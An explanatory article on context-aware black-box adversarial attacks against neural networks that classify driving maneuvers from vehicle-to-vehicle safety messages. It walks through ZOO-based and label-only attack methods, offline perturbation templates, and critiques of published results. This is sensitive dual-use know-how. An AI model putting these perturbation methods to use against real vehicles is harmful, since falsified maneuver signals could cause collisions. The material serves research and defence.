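# Context-aware black-box attacks on neural networks that classify driving maneuvers

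## Driving-maneuver classifiers and how inputs can mislead them

A driving-maneuver classifier is a neural network that assigns a short stretch of signals about a vehicle's motion to a class such as left turn, lane change or braking. Some designs for connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs), which exchange radio messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment, include such a network so that a car can interpret what nearby vehicles are doing. Around 2020, researchers at the University of Virginia began to study how slight changes to the signals could produce the wrong class. Their work included an attack fitted to the traffic situation, which Sarker, Shen and Sen (2021) presented in *A Context-aware Black-box Adversarial Attack for Deep Driving Maneuver Classification Models*.

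Suppose one car follows another toward an intersection. The leading car broadcasts its speed, brake status and steering angle several times a second. Its reported speed falls, the brake status switches to on, and the steering angle grows. The classifier in the following car outputs "left turn", and the following car slows down. If the output had been "lane keeping", the car might have held its speed and closed the gap. Haiying Shen of the University of Virginia describes this arrangement and an attack on it in a seminar abstract published by C2M2, a transportation research center at Clemson University. In the attack, someone adds an unnoticeable change to the reported signals so that the network in the victim's car outputs the wrong class, which may lead to congestion or a crash.

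### The basic safety message

The leading car sends its reports in a standard format, the basic safety message (BSM). SAE International's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024) defines the format; V2X stands for "vehicle-to-everything". Each BSM has a core block of fourteen entries and an optional second part. The core block starts with a message counter, a temporary identifier for the sender and a time mark, followed by latitude, longitude, elevation and an estimate of positional accuracy. It then gives the transmission state, speed, heading, steering wheel angle, acceleration, brake status and vehicle size. The acceleration entry covers three axes plus yaw rate, which is how fast the vehicle rotates about its vertical axis. The brake entry covers the brakes at each wheel and systems such as anti-lock braking and stability control.

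SAE International leaves the sending rate to other standards but gives ten messages a second as typical, or fewer when the radio channel is congested. McGurrin (2012), in *Vehicle Information Exchange Needs for Mobility Applications*, put their range at about 1,000 meters. The messages originally traveled over a dedicated short-range radio link, and cellular links can now carry them too.

No entry in the core block names the maneuver, so a receiver that needs it has to infer it. Most of the planned uses need something simpler. Iteris' *VS02*, a description of vehicle-to-vehicle safety services, lists warnings about hard braking ahead, forward collisions, blind spots and lane changes, crossing traffic, left turns and loss of control. Labeling every neighboring vehicle's maneuver with a neural network goes beyond these warnings, and the existence of the message standard is not evidence that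 cars on the road do it.

For security, SAE International refers to a companion standard, IEEE 1609.2, which provides digital signatures. A receiver can use a signature to verify the sender's credentials and confirm that nobody altered the message on the way. But a signature doesn't guarantee that the reported speed is true, because a malicious vehicle with valid credentials can sign false figures.

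A BSM is also almost entirely a snapshot, as McGurrin pointed out, so a receiver has to build the history itself by storing successive messages and lining them up. The result is a table with one row per signal and one column per time step. Here is an invented example covering the start of a left turn:

| Signal | 0.0 s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 15.0 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
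| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Brake status (1 = on) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steering wheel angle (degrees) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

In general the table has *m* signals and *n* time steps, in the notation of *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2022). A window is the stretch of time steps that the classifier takes as input at once. A three-second window of these four signals, at ten messages a second, has 4 rows and 30 columns, or 120 numbers. An attacker who controls the sender's reports can in principle alter any of them.

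### From the table to a label

A recurrent network reads the table column by column. At each step, it updates an internal state, a list of numbers that summarizes the columns so far. The usual variant is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), in which learned multipliers called gates set how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new column to add. This lets a brake signal from two seconds ago still affect the result.

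A convolutional network instead slides small filters along the time axis. Each filter multiplies a few adjacent columns by learned weights and adds up the products, so its output is large wherever the signals have a particular shape, such as a falling speed with a growing steering angle. Later layers combine these local results into longer patterns. The two designs can also be combined, as in the network Shen and colleagues used for their experiments on driving data, which had both LSTM and convolutional layers.

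The classifier's last layers produce one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For a class *i* with score *z*ᵢ, the probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all classes *j*. Scores of 2.0 for left turn, 1.0 for braking and 0.1 for lane keeping become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the classifier outputs "left turn". *Driving Intention Recognition and Lane Change Prediction on the Highway* (2019) describes a small network of this kind. An LSTM with a state of 150 numbers takes in three seconds of sensor data and estimated characteristics of the driving, and the network outputs probabilities for left lane change, right lane change and lane keeping.

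The definition of a maneuver is partly the designer's choice. *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2018) defines a vehicle as braking if its average speed over the period ahead is less than 0.8 times its present speed. A car moving at 20 m/s is therefore classed as braking if it then averages 15.9 m/s, but as driving normally if it averages 16.1 m/s. Near such a boundary, a small change in the input can change the label even without an attacker. The attacks in this field matter because they also target input windows that the classifier would otherwise label correctly.

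### Related models that also use driving data

Several other kinds of model work from similar data, and results about them do not carry over automatically.

In-cabin classifiers use video of the driver. Rong, Akata and Kasneci (2020), in *Driver Intention Anticipation Based on In-Cabin and Driving Scene Monitoring*, combined such video with video of the road to anticipate the driver's next maneuver. The output resembles that of a maneuver classifier, but an attacker would have to alter images recorded inside the car, which a false radio message cannot do. Some systems mix inputs, such as the one in *Driving Maneuver Detection via Sequence Learning from Vehicle Signals and Video Images* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which uses vehicle signals, video and a representation of the driving context.

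Trajectory predictors output future positions, and researchers judge them by the distance between the predicted path and the real one, so an attacker often has no single wrong class to aim for. But some predictors contain a maneuver classifier. *Maneuver-Aware Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2021) uses one softmax layer to give probabilities for lane keeping and for left and right lane changes, and another for constant speed, speeding up and slowing down. The system then converts each result to a vector with a 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, and passes it to the part that predicts the path. A lane change with a probability of 0.51 therefore reaches that part in the same form as one with a probability of 0.99. An attack that makes the classifier only slightly favor the wrong class could have the same effect there as one that makes it highly confident.

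Intrusion detectors check whether messages on a car's internal network are legitimate or injected, whatever maneuver the car is making. That network is usually the CAN bus, over which the car's electronic control units broadcast to one another. In *Driving Behavior Analysis through CAN Bus Data in an Uncontrolled Environment*, Fugiglando, Massaro and colleagues (2017) recorded 2,418 CAN bus signals from ten Audi cars with 64 drivers, and used eight, including pedal, steering and speed signals, to group the drivers by habit. A maneuver classifier could run on the same recordings, but an attacker would reach it by a different route from one who sends false BSMs to a neighboring car.

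### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change, written δ, that an attacker adds to an input *x* so that the model's output for *x* + δ is wrong. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) traces the idea to 2014 work on image recognition and restates it for time series as the problem of finding the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class while keeping every value within a permitted range. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this an evasion attack, which it defines as an attack on a model that has already been trained. Corrupting the training data is called poisoning.

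Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Researchers study this case mainly to test a model against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the resulting labels or probabilities. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the learned weights.

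NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they rely on interfaces that are open to ordinary users. That reasoning applies better to an online service than to a car, because a classifier inside a vehicle doesn't have to give outsiders an interface, and someone driving alongside can see at most how the car behaves. The term "black-box" describes what the attacker knows about the model and doesn't specify how the attacker would obtain the model's outputs.

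A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, such as "lane keeping" for a car that is turning left. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong class counts as success. The success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, but what counts as an attempt varies. Shen and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, so with five classes a single window would yield four attempts. Success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks are not directly comparable.

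Each input submitted to the model is a query, and the number of queries is a measure of a black-box attack's efficiency. Shen and colleagues set a limit of 2,000, which is modest on a computer that holds a copy of the model. But if each query had to be sent as a new BSM, at ten per second, 2,000 queries would take 200 seconds, and the maneuver would be long over. An average query count also depends on whether it includes failed attempts, which often exhaust the limit.

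The size of a perturbation has two common measures. L2 distance is its overall magnitude: square every change, add the squares and take the square root, or √(Σδᵢ²). L0 distance is the number of values that changed at all. The speed row from the earlier table shows how they can disagree:

| Speed series (m/s) | L2 distance | L0 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 15.0, 15.0, 14.8, 14.5, 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
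| All values raised by 0.1: 15.1, 15.1, 14.9, 14.6, 14.2 | √(5 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.22 | 5 |
| Third value raised by 0.3: 15.0, 15.0, 15.1, 14.5, 14.1 | √(0.3²) = 0.30 | 1 |

The uniform shift is smaller than the single change by L2 but larger by L0. Shen and colleagues prefer L0 for measuring how hard a perturbation is to notice, arguing that people are less likely to spot a change confined to a few values. This is doubtful for vehicle signals. In the last row of the table, the car speeds up just as its brakes come on, then loses 0.6 m/s in a tenth of a second. That is a deceleration of 6 m/s², while the acceleration signal shows 3 m/s². The uniform shift changes five times as many values but preserves the differences between consecutive speeds, so they still match the acceleration signal. A drawback of L2 is that, when a perturbation covers several signals, it adds meters per second to degrees unless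 the signals are first put on a common scale.

### Three uses of "context"

Neither distance accounts for the road, the other vehicles or the physical relationships between the signals. Researchers include these factors as "context", but they use the word to mean different things.

One use of context is to limit the perturbation. In the C2M2 seminar abstract, the change must not be noticeable "in the current traffic context", and the attacker must find it in near real time. A speed swing of half a meter per second would attract little attention in stop-and-go traffic, where speeds vary constantly, but would look odd from a car moving steadily on an empty highway. The permitted size of a perturbation therefore depends on the situation, which a fixed cap on L2 or L0 cannot express.

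An attacker can also use context to judge when a wrong output would do harm. Sarker and Shen (2019), in *A Data-Driven Misbehavior Detection System for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, consider a vehicle that sends a false emergency-brake alert to the cars behind it. Whether those cars collide depends on the gaps between them and on how far each travels before it stops. If two of them are moving at 25 m/s and brake equally hard, but the rear one starts a second later, the gap between them shrinks by 25 meters, so they collide if they were 20 meters apart but not if they were 40. A report on research that the U.S. Department of Transportation funded from 2024 to 2026 warns that manipulated traffic information may also cause disturbances beyond the vehicle under attack. The false brake alert, however, is an outright false message and would work even on a receiver with no neural network. An adversarial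 perturbation depends on the classifier's particular weaknesses, and may change the signals so little that a person looking at them would still name the right maneuver.

A defender can also use context to detect false reports. In the design by Sarker and Shen, a car predicts the sender's speed, acceleration, braking and steering from the sender's earlier messages and the surrounding traffic flow, then compares the prediction with the report. This form of misbehavior detection works best against large falsehoods. For example, a car that reports an emergency stop but keeps moving will soon contradict its own report. A uniform shift of 0.1 m/s, however, would probably pass any check loose enough to allow for normal variation in driving.

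## How an attacker finds a misleading signal from the classifier's outputs alone

Adding random noise to the signals rarely makes a classifier mistake a left turn for lane keeping. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) compares several attacks on time-series classifiers. Random perturbations succeeded in 1.4% of attempts on one dataset and 2.7% on another, while a white-box attack that followed the model's gradient succeeded in 85% and 50%. The gradient shows how fast the result changes as each input value rises. Calculating it exactly requires the network's weights, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. But an attacker who can see the class probabilities can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and comparing the results. Shen and colleagues based their attacks on this idea.

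### The quantity to minimize

Their starting point was ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimization, which means optimization that uses a function's values but not its derivatives. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, developed it for image classifiers by adapting a white-box attack. The method looks for the altered input *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x*₀‖² + *c* · *f*(*x*)

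Here *x*₀ is the original input, so the first term is the square of the L2 distance. The second term is a penalty *f*, and the constant *c* sets how much the penalty counts relative to the distance. For an untargeted attack, the penalty is

*f*(*x*) = max(log *p*(true) − log *p*(other), 0)

where *p*(true) is the probability of the true class and *p*(other) is the highest probability among the remaining classes. The penalty is positive while the true class leads, and reaches zero once another class catches up. A targeted attack instead penalizes the lead of the strongest other class over the target. An attacker who wants the wrong class to win clearly can replace the zero with a negative number, so that the search continues until the wrong class has a margin.

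In the earlier example, the classifier gave left turn 0.66, braking 0.24 and lane keeping 0.10. The untargeted penalty is about 1.0, and the penalty for an attack targeting lane keeping is about 1.9. These are also the differences between the raw scores (2.0 − 1.0 and 2.0 − 0.1), because the logarithm undoes the exponential in the softmax function.

Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential because trained networks often give one class nearly all the probability. Suppose an attacker narrows the gap between the scores in a two-class classifier from 10 to 9. The gap between the probabilities falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9998, but the gap between the logarithms of the probabilities falls from 10 to 9, which is much easier to detect.

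Shen and colleagues print an untargeted formula without the logarithm, although their experiments were targeted. With that formula, the penalty in the example would be 0.66 − 0.24 = 0.42. They set *c* to 10,000, which turns the penalty into 4,200, while a perturbation with an L2 distance of 0.30 adds less than 1 to the sum. The search therefore gives almost no weight to keeping the perturbation small until the class changes.

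### Two queries for each value

To estimate one slope, the attacker submits the input twice, with a single value raised by a small step *h* and then lowered by *h*:

slope ≈ (*f*(*x* + *h*·*e*) − *f*(*x* − *h*·*e*)) / 2*h*

The symbol *e* stands for a table with a 1 in the chosen position and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the chosen value is a speed of 14.8 m/s and the step is 0.1. If the penalty is 0.40 at 14.9 m/s and 0.44 at 14.7 m/s, the slope is (0.40 − 0.44) / 0.2, or −0.2. The attacker therefore raises the reported speed slightly, because a higher value lowers the penalty.

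A window of four signals over 50 time steps has 200 values, so estimating one full gradient takes 400 queries. Shen and colleagues' limit of 2,000 queries would allow five full gradients, each enough for one small change to the signals.

The image network that Chen and colleagues attacked takes 268,203 input values, so one full gradient would require 536,406 queries. ZOO instead picks values at random and updates them without waiting for the rest of the gradient. A standard rule called ADAM sets the size of each update. It divides a running average of the value's slope by the square root of a running average of the squared slope, so the first update to a value has nearly the same size whether the slope is steep or shallow. In the settings of Shen and colleagues, that size is 0.025, and the attack runs for at most 500 iterations. With one value per iteration, each value in a 200-value window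 would receive 2.5 updates on average and move by well under 0.1 in the data's units.

A driving window of 200 values is smaller than even a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, so it doesn't fit Shen and colleagues' argument that time series make the query problem worse because they have more dimensions than images. The difficulty in their experiments comes more from the limit of 2,000 queries, which forces ZOO to stop early. When Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) ran ZOO on such digits in *AutoZOOM*, it needed between 13,000 and 36,000 queries on average before its first success, depending on the settings. On large photographs it needed 2.2 million and succeeded in 76% of attempts.

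AutoZOOM, which Tu and colleagues proposed, saves queries by changing all the values at once in a random pattern and measuring how the penalty changes. This takes two queries regardless of the number of values, but the estimate is rough because it gives the slope in only one direction. Averaging over *q* random patterns improves the estimate and takes *q* + 1 queries. AutoZOOM also saves queries by searching for a perturbation with fewer values than the input, then enlarging it to the input's size with either ordinary image resizing or a decoder, a network trained to expand compressed data. On the handwritten digits, the version with a decoder cut the average from 35,738 queries to 2,428 at the same settings. On the photographs, it needed 13,525 queries and succeeded every time.

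These savings may not carry over to driving signals. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are often similar, so an enlarged pattern can blend in. Enlarging a short pattern in a driving window spreads changes over many time steps, and possibly over signals that have to agree with one another.

### Steps too small to register

Chen and colleagues used a step of 0.0001 in all their experiments. In theory, smaller steps give more accurate slopes, since the error shrinks with the square of the step size. But Shen and colleagues found that on time-series networks the estimated slope was often exactly zero. When that happens, the attacker has used two queries without learning which way to move.

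They attribute the zeros to the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common network component that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If an input value affects only units that are at zero, changing it by 0.0001 will probably leave them there, and the output stays the same. A larger change may push a unit above zero.

Rounding may also cause some of the zeros. When one class has nearly all the probability, a tiny nudge to the input can change the gap between the class probabilities by less than the computer can record. The logarithm in the original ZOO penalty reduces this problem, because computers store very small probabilities with good relative precision. If Shen and colleagues ran the penalty as printed, some of the zeros may come from the missing logarithm rather than from anything specific to time series.

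They tried steps of 0.0001, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 to test the effect of step size. Success rates usually jumped at the larger values and then leveled off. In response, they developed Ada-ZOO, which starts with a large step and reduces it whenever the estimated slope is zero. In their example, the step goes from 6 to 4, then 2, then 0.0001.

Shrinking the step after a zero slope is odd if small steps cause zero slopes, because it makes another zero more likely. A smaller step would help only where the large one overshoots, for example where raising and lowering the value both lead to the same penalty. Most of the benefit probably comes from starting with a large step. But the settings listed for the main comparison give an initial step of 0.1, not 6, and from 0.1 the published procedure would drop to 0.0001 at the first zero, so it is unclear which steps produced the reported results.

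Large steps can also make the attacker's queries easier to detect, even when the final perturbation is small. If the signals were in their original units, a step of 6 around a speed of 14.8 m/s would mean submitting windows in which a single reading jumps to 20.8 or drops to 8.8 m/s. Nobody would notice these windows on a computer that holds the model, but if the attacker had to broadcast them, even a crude check on the speed would catch them.

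### Fewer changes in better places

Ada-ZOO searches for a perturbation with a small L2 distance and may leave many tiny changes across the window. ZOO-L0 starts from a successful Ada-ZOO perturbation and removes these changes one at a time. It sets the smallest change to zero, then runs the search again on the remaining values. If the new perturbation still works and its L2 distance is no more than 1.1 times the original, ZOO-L0 keeps it and removes the next smallest change. Otherwise, it stops.

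Suppose a perturbation raises one speed by 0.30 and another by 0.02, and lowers a steering angle by 0.25. ZOO-L0 would first drop the 0.02 change and let the other two grow slightly to compensate. The result is not always the smallest possible set of changes, because a value that looks unimportant early on may be part of a better combination, and the procedure never goes back to values it has dropped.

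Both procedures also treat every input as a number that can change by any amount. Brake status in a BSM is either on or off, so changing it by 0.025 is meaningless, but the published steps don't rule this out. If an attacker rounded the brake value back to 0 or 1, the signal might no longer mislead the classifier. The steps also don't require speed and acceleration to be consistent with each other.

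ZOO-MWU tries to save queries by choosing which values to work on. It borrows from the multiplicative weight update, a decision method that gives several advisers equal weight and then adjusts the weights according to how well each performs. Here, each position in the window is an adviser. The attack takes the running average *v* that ADAM already keeps for that position and converts it into a selection score:

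*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(α*v*))

With α at −0.1, as in the experiments, a position with *v* = 0 scores 0.50 and one with *v* = 10 scores 0.73. The attack next updates the position with the highest score. An α closer to zero makes the scores more similar, so past results count for less. Other researchers have used tree-based search to choose where to change a time series.

A second version of ZOO-MWU uses results from earlier windows to guide its attacks on later ones. After each successful attack, it squares the change made at each position, divides each square by the sum of the squares, and adds the results to a shared record. Changes of 1, 2 and 3 would add 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14, so positions with large changes gain the most. The attack then favors those positions in later windows. For example, if the classifier is especially sensitive to the steering angle near the end of a window, the attack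 might start there next time. Because later windows benefit from queries made on earlier ones, this version's query count per window understates the number of queries needed to attack a single window in isolation.

### Ten pairings, one with driving data

Shen and colleagues tested these methods, and a combination of all three, against ZOO and AutoZOOM. The four datasets contained Arabic speech, electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of the brain's electrical activity, human activity measured by body-worn sensors, and driving. Of the three network designs, one combined an LSTM with a convolutional network, the second added an attention mechanism, which weights some time steps more than others, and the third had no LSTM. They used all three designs with each non-driving dataset but only the attention design with the driving data, for a total of ten pairings.

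There were 14,735 attacks for human activity, 11,000 for speech, 4,758 for driving and 126 for EEG. The driving total counts attempts rather than independent drives, and many windows can come from one trip.

Shen and colleagues also don't describe the classes their driving classifier had to recognize. They introduce their work with maneuver classification, but for the driving data they cite *Know Your Master* by Kwak, Woo and Kim (2017), a paper on detecting car theft by checking whether the usual driver is at the wheel. On Kwak, Woo and Kim's page for the recordings, *driving dataset*, the classes are ten drivers, labeled A to J, who drove for about 23 hours in total in Seoul. Shen and colleagues may have added maneuver labels, or they may have attacked a network that identifies drivers. In the second case, the experiment would still concern real vehicle signals, but its success rate would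 be weak evidence of how easily a left turn can pass as lane keeping.

Nor is there a separate number for driving. Shen and colleagues show the success rate for each pairing only as bars in a chart. Their text puts plain ZOO at around 75% for the first three pairings, all on speech or EEG data, and reports a sharp drop for the last six, which include driving. Averages over all the pairings are available:

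| Method | Average success rate | Queries compared with ZOO | Values changed (L0) compared with ZOO | L2 distance compared with AutoZOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 50% | – | – | smallest of all |
| AutoZOOM | 60% | fewer | more | – |
| Ada-ZOO | 72% | 25% fewer | 29% fewer | 80% smaller |
| ZOO-L0 | 71% | 15% fewer | 38% fewer | 80% smaller |
| ZOO-MWU | 74% | 11% fewer | 33% fewer | 81% smaller |
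| All three combined | 76% | 29% fewer | 64% fewer | 84% smaller |

These averages barely constrain the success rate for the driving pairing. With each pairing weighted equally, the combined method could average 76% with a driving success rate anywhere from zero, if the other nine pairings averaged 84%, to 100%, if they averaged 73%.

The row for ZOO-MWU also conflicts with the rest of the paper. It lists an average success rate of 74%, but Shen and colleagues describe ZOO-MWU as a 43% improvement over ZOO, which would put the rate at about 72%. The difference is small, but at 72% ZOO-MWU would be no more successful than Ada-ZOO.

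### What the headline gains compare

According to the paper's abstract, success rates are up to 51% higher, with 25% fewer queries and 84% less perturbation. The 51% is a relative gain. The combined method succeeded in 76% of attempts and ZOO in 50%, a difference of 26 percentage points. Against AutoZOOM, the stronger of the two older methods, the difference is 16 points.

For the combined method, the other two figures use AutoZOOM as the baseline. The choice of baseline makes little difference to the query saving, which is slightly larger against ZOO, at 29%. It makes a large difference to perturbation size, because AutoZOOM produced by far the largest L2 distances of the six methods and plain ZOO produced the smallest. All four new methods were slightly worse than ZOO on this measure. The combined method's 26-point advantage in success rate and its sixfold reduction in perturbation size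 are therefore measured against different older methods.

The reduction in the number of changed values is more convincing, because the combined method changed 64% fewer values than ZOO and 65% fewer than AutoZOOM. However, the distances include only successful attacks, and the methods succeeded on different windows. ZOO's successes probably include a greater share of windows that started close to a class boundary and needed only a small change. Comparing the methods on the windows where they all succeeded would remove this bias.

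Leaving out failures also affects the query counts, this time to the disadvantage of the new methods. Shen and colleagues describe the count as an average for successful attacks. If every failed attempt uses the full 2,000 queries, ZOO needs another 2,000 queries per success, because it fails once for each success. The combined method fails about 0.32 times for each success, which adds only about 630. With failed attempts included, the combined method would therefore save considerably more than 29% of the queries.

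Together, the results give good reason to think that larger steps and a better choice of values help when queries are scarce. Ada-ZOO alone accounts for 22 of the 26 points. However, the results are weak evidence about maneuver classifiers.

### What the attacker would have to observe

All these methods use the classifier's probabilities, which nobody outside the car would normally see. Even the label is hard to infer from the car's behavior, let alone a change in the label's probability from 0.66 to 0.65, because the car might slow down in response to its own radar, its driver or a lower speed limit.

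Chen and colleagues assumed much better access, through something like a phone app that accepts any image and returns confidence scores. They call an attack "no-box" when the attacker cannot query the model at all, and an attacker who merely drives near the target has almost as little access.

Sending the queries by radio would also be very slow. Each query is a whole window of 50 time steps, not the single message assumed in the earlier figure of 200 seconds for 2,000 queries. At ten messages a second, a fresh window takes five seconds to send, so the 400 queries for one full gradient would take about 33 minutes. Overlapping windows would be quicker, but the attacker could no longer freely choose every value in each one.

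An attacker could more plausibly experiment in advance on a copy of the classifier, for example in a developer's test software. If the copy exposes its weights, the attacker can calculate the gradient and does not need ZOO. Black-box methods are useful when the copy accepts arbitrary windows but reveals only their probabilities. The attack would then depend on the version in the car behaving the same way.

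A manufacturer can also make the probabilities less informative by truncating them or adding noise. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026) notes that this can easily counter attacks that use scores. The effect depends on the attacker's step size. In the speed example, where the slope was −0.2, a step of 0.0001 changes the penalty by 0.00004 between the two queries, which rounding the probabilities to two decimal places would usually hide. A step of 0.1 changes the penalty by 0.04, which would still show after rounding. The larger steps that Shen and colleagues introduced to avoid zero slopes might therefore also help the attacker against rounding.

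### Attacks that need only the label

An attacker who sees only the model's label can still search for the point at which it changes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, regard this label-only setting as the most practical for image classifiers, since many commercial systems withhold their confidence scores. They describe a common two-stage procedure. The attacker first finds any change, however large, that produces a wrong label, then locates the class boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between the original and altered inputs. After that, the attacker varies the pattern of the change and keeps the patterns that reach the boundary at a smaller size.

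For a driving window of 200 values stored signal by signal, one such method, RayS, would first raise every value equally and find how large the rise must be to change the label. It would then lower the first half of the values, speed and acceleration, instead of raising them, and keep the switch if a smaller change now suffices. It would repeat this test on the second half, then on each quarter (one signal), each eighth, and so on down to single values. Each comparison needs its own search for the boundary. Locating the boundary to within 1% of the starting interval takes seven queries, because seven halvings divide the interval by 128.

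According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection*, label-only attacks need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. The number could be lower for driving windows, which have fewer input values than large photographs, since methods like RayS rapidly become less efficient as the number of values grows, as Liu and colleagues observe. Another method they describe, SignOpt, typically tries 200 random directions for each gradient estimate. For a large photograph, this is a tiny fraction of the queries ZOO would need for a full gradient, though it gives much cruder information. For a 200-value window, it is half of ZOO's 400 queries.

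Liu and colleagues also reduced the number of queries needed to attack image classifiers by choosing a better starting pattern. They derived it from how quickly brightness varies across the original image, which takes no queries. Blacklight, a defense that looks for suspiciously similar queries, did not detect their attack at all. The approach depends on regularities in images, so someone would have to find equivalents in speed and steering data before it could work on a maneuver classifier.

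The nearest automotive result is *Adversarial Manipulation of CAN Bus IDS*, in which Barletta, Caivano and colleagues tried two label-only attacks on intrusion detectors, models that classify messages on a car's internal network. The Boundary attack takes random steps along the class boundary. HopSkipJump samples points near the boundary to estimate its orientation, then moves more directly. Both reduced the detectors' weighted accuracy by about 70%, but the Boundary attack ran so much faster that Barletta and colleagues considered it more suitable. This is surprising, since Liu and colleagues describe the same attack as extremely inefficient in its use of queries on images. The experiment shows that an attack can work on vehicle data without the classifier's probabilities. However, the attacker could submit messages and read the detector's decision every time, and an attacker could not read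 the decisions of a car following in traffic this way.

### Attacks prepared on a substitute model

An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without querying the target classifier. The attacker trains a substitute classifier for the same task, uses its gradients to build a perturbation, and sends the perturbed input to the target. This can work because networks trained on similar data often make similar mistakes. The attacker could also compute perturbations before the drive, which would help because maneuvers are short.

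The main obstacle is building a good enough substitute. According to *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026), the substitute should have the same training data as the target and ideally a similar design and settings. An outsider is unlikely to have a car manufacturer's training data. Liu and colleagues report that attacks guided by a substitute weaken considerably when its design differs from the target's or the data come from a different setting. For example, two maneuver classifiers might use windows of different lengths, only one might include steering angle, or they might define braking differently.

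In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025), an undefended radio signal classifier still had an accuracy of about 64% against perturbations built on two substitute networks, even though the substitutes were also transformers, which should have helped the attacks transfer. The other 36% includes any signals that the target would have misclassified anyway. A targeted attack on a maneuver classifier would probably succeed less often, because it has to produce one particular wrong class.

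A misleading signal is more likely to transfer to the target classifier if the attacker makes the substitute clearly favor the wrong class. The attacker can do this with the margin in ZOO's penalty, which comes from Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Chen and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner set the margin to zero when attacking a model directly but suggested a large one for transfer. A larger margin requires a larger perturbation, which is easier for a plausibility check to catch.

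To speed up the attack, Baronov and colleagues train a second network, a generator, that takes in a time series and outputs a perturbation in a single pass. Once trained, it needs neither queries nor gradients, so it could respond to signals as they arrive. They describe the setting as black-box, but the generator's training uses the target's gradients. An alternative version learns from stored perturbations, which also require gradients to produce. They tested the attack on three datasets, each with a single signal and two classes, which is much simpler than classifying several maneuvers from several signals. An attacker without access to the car's classifier would have to train the generator on a substitute, and the generator's speed would not make its perturbations transfer better to the car's classifier.

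## Attacks tested on recorded driving signals

An attacker has little time to search for a perturbation while the car is moving, and a perturbation prepared entirely in advance may not suit the drive. The University of Virginia group combined the two approaches. Before the drive, the attacker derives rough perturbations from recordings of real driving. During the drive, the attacker picks one and adjusts it with a small number of queries.

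### Five papers in three years

Sarker and colleagues presented their first attack on maneuver classifiers in 2020 and three more in 2021. They presented the context-aware attack at a networking conference in July 2021. *A Suspicion-Free Black-box Adversarial Attack for Deep Driving Maneuver Classification Models* (Sarker, Shen and Sen, 2021) appeared at a distributed-computing conference the same month, and *Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for Deep Driving Maneuver Classification Models* (Sarker, Shen and colleagues, 2021) followed in October. The fifth paper, from 2023, concerns misalignment, which occurs when the classifier's window starts at a different moment from the one the attacker planned for.

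The context-aware and suspicion-free attacks appeared within a day of each other in 2021, so the group must have developed them at the same time, even though the titles suggest a series in which each attack repairs a fault in the one before. Shen presented the work as a whole in the C2M2 seminar that August, criticizing earlier attacks in general for taking too long to generate and producing changes that would stand out in traffic.

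The research had a defensive purpose. The Commonwealth Cyber Initiative's *Adversarial Attack Creation and Control in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* describes a project, led by Shen, to create mock attacks and study how to protect vehicles from them. It opens with the example of a vehicle that turns left instead of right and causes an accident. Fooling a maneuver classifier would instead make the victim vehicle misread a neighboring car's maneuver, which wouldn't by itself change the victim's own route.

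### A starting point from recorded drives

According to the seminar abstract, published by C2M2, the group first looked for patterns in real driving data and used them to design what it calls offline perturbations. The online stage then starts from an offline perturbation instead of from the unaltered signals.

An invented example shows how this could work, though the group's own construction may differ. Suppose an attacker has many recorded windows of left turns and of lane keeping. In the average left turn, the car ends the window at 8 m/s with the steering wheel at 90 degrees. In the average lane-keeping window, it ends at 15 m/s with the wheel straight. Subtracting the first average from the second, at every time step, gives a template that points from "left turn" toward "lane keeping". The attacker can add a fraction of this template to a new left turn:

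| Share of template added | Final speed (m/s) | Final steering angle (degrees) | Probability of left turn | Probability of lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 8.7 | 81 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 9.4 | 72 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 10.1 | 63 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

The class changes between 20% and 30%. Three more queries, each halving the remaining interval, would locate the change to within 1.25 percentage points. The attacker would then have found a working perturbation with seven queries, fewer than ZOO needs to estimate the slopes of four values.

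At a share of 100%, the altered signals would be those of a car keeping its lane. Any good classifier would then output "lane keeping", and the attack would be an ordinary false report. The smaller the share that changes the class, the more the attack depends on a weakness in the classifier.

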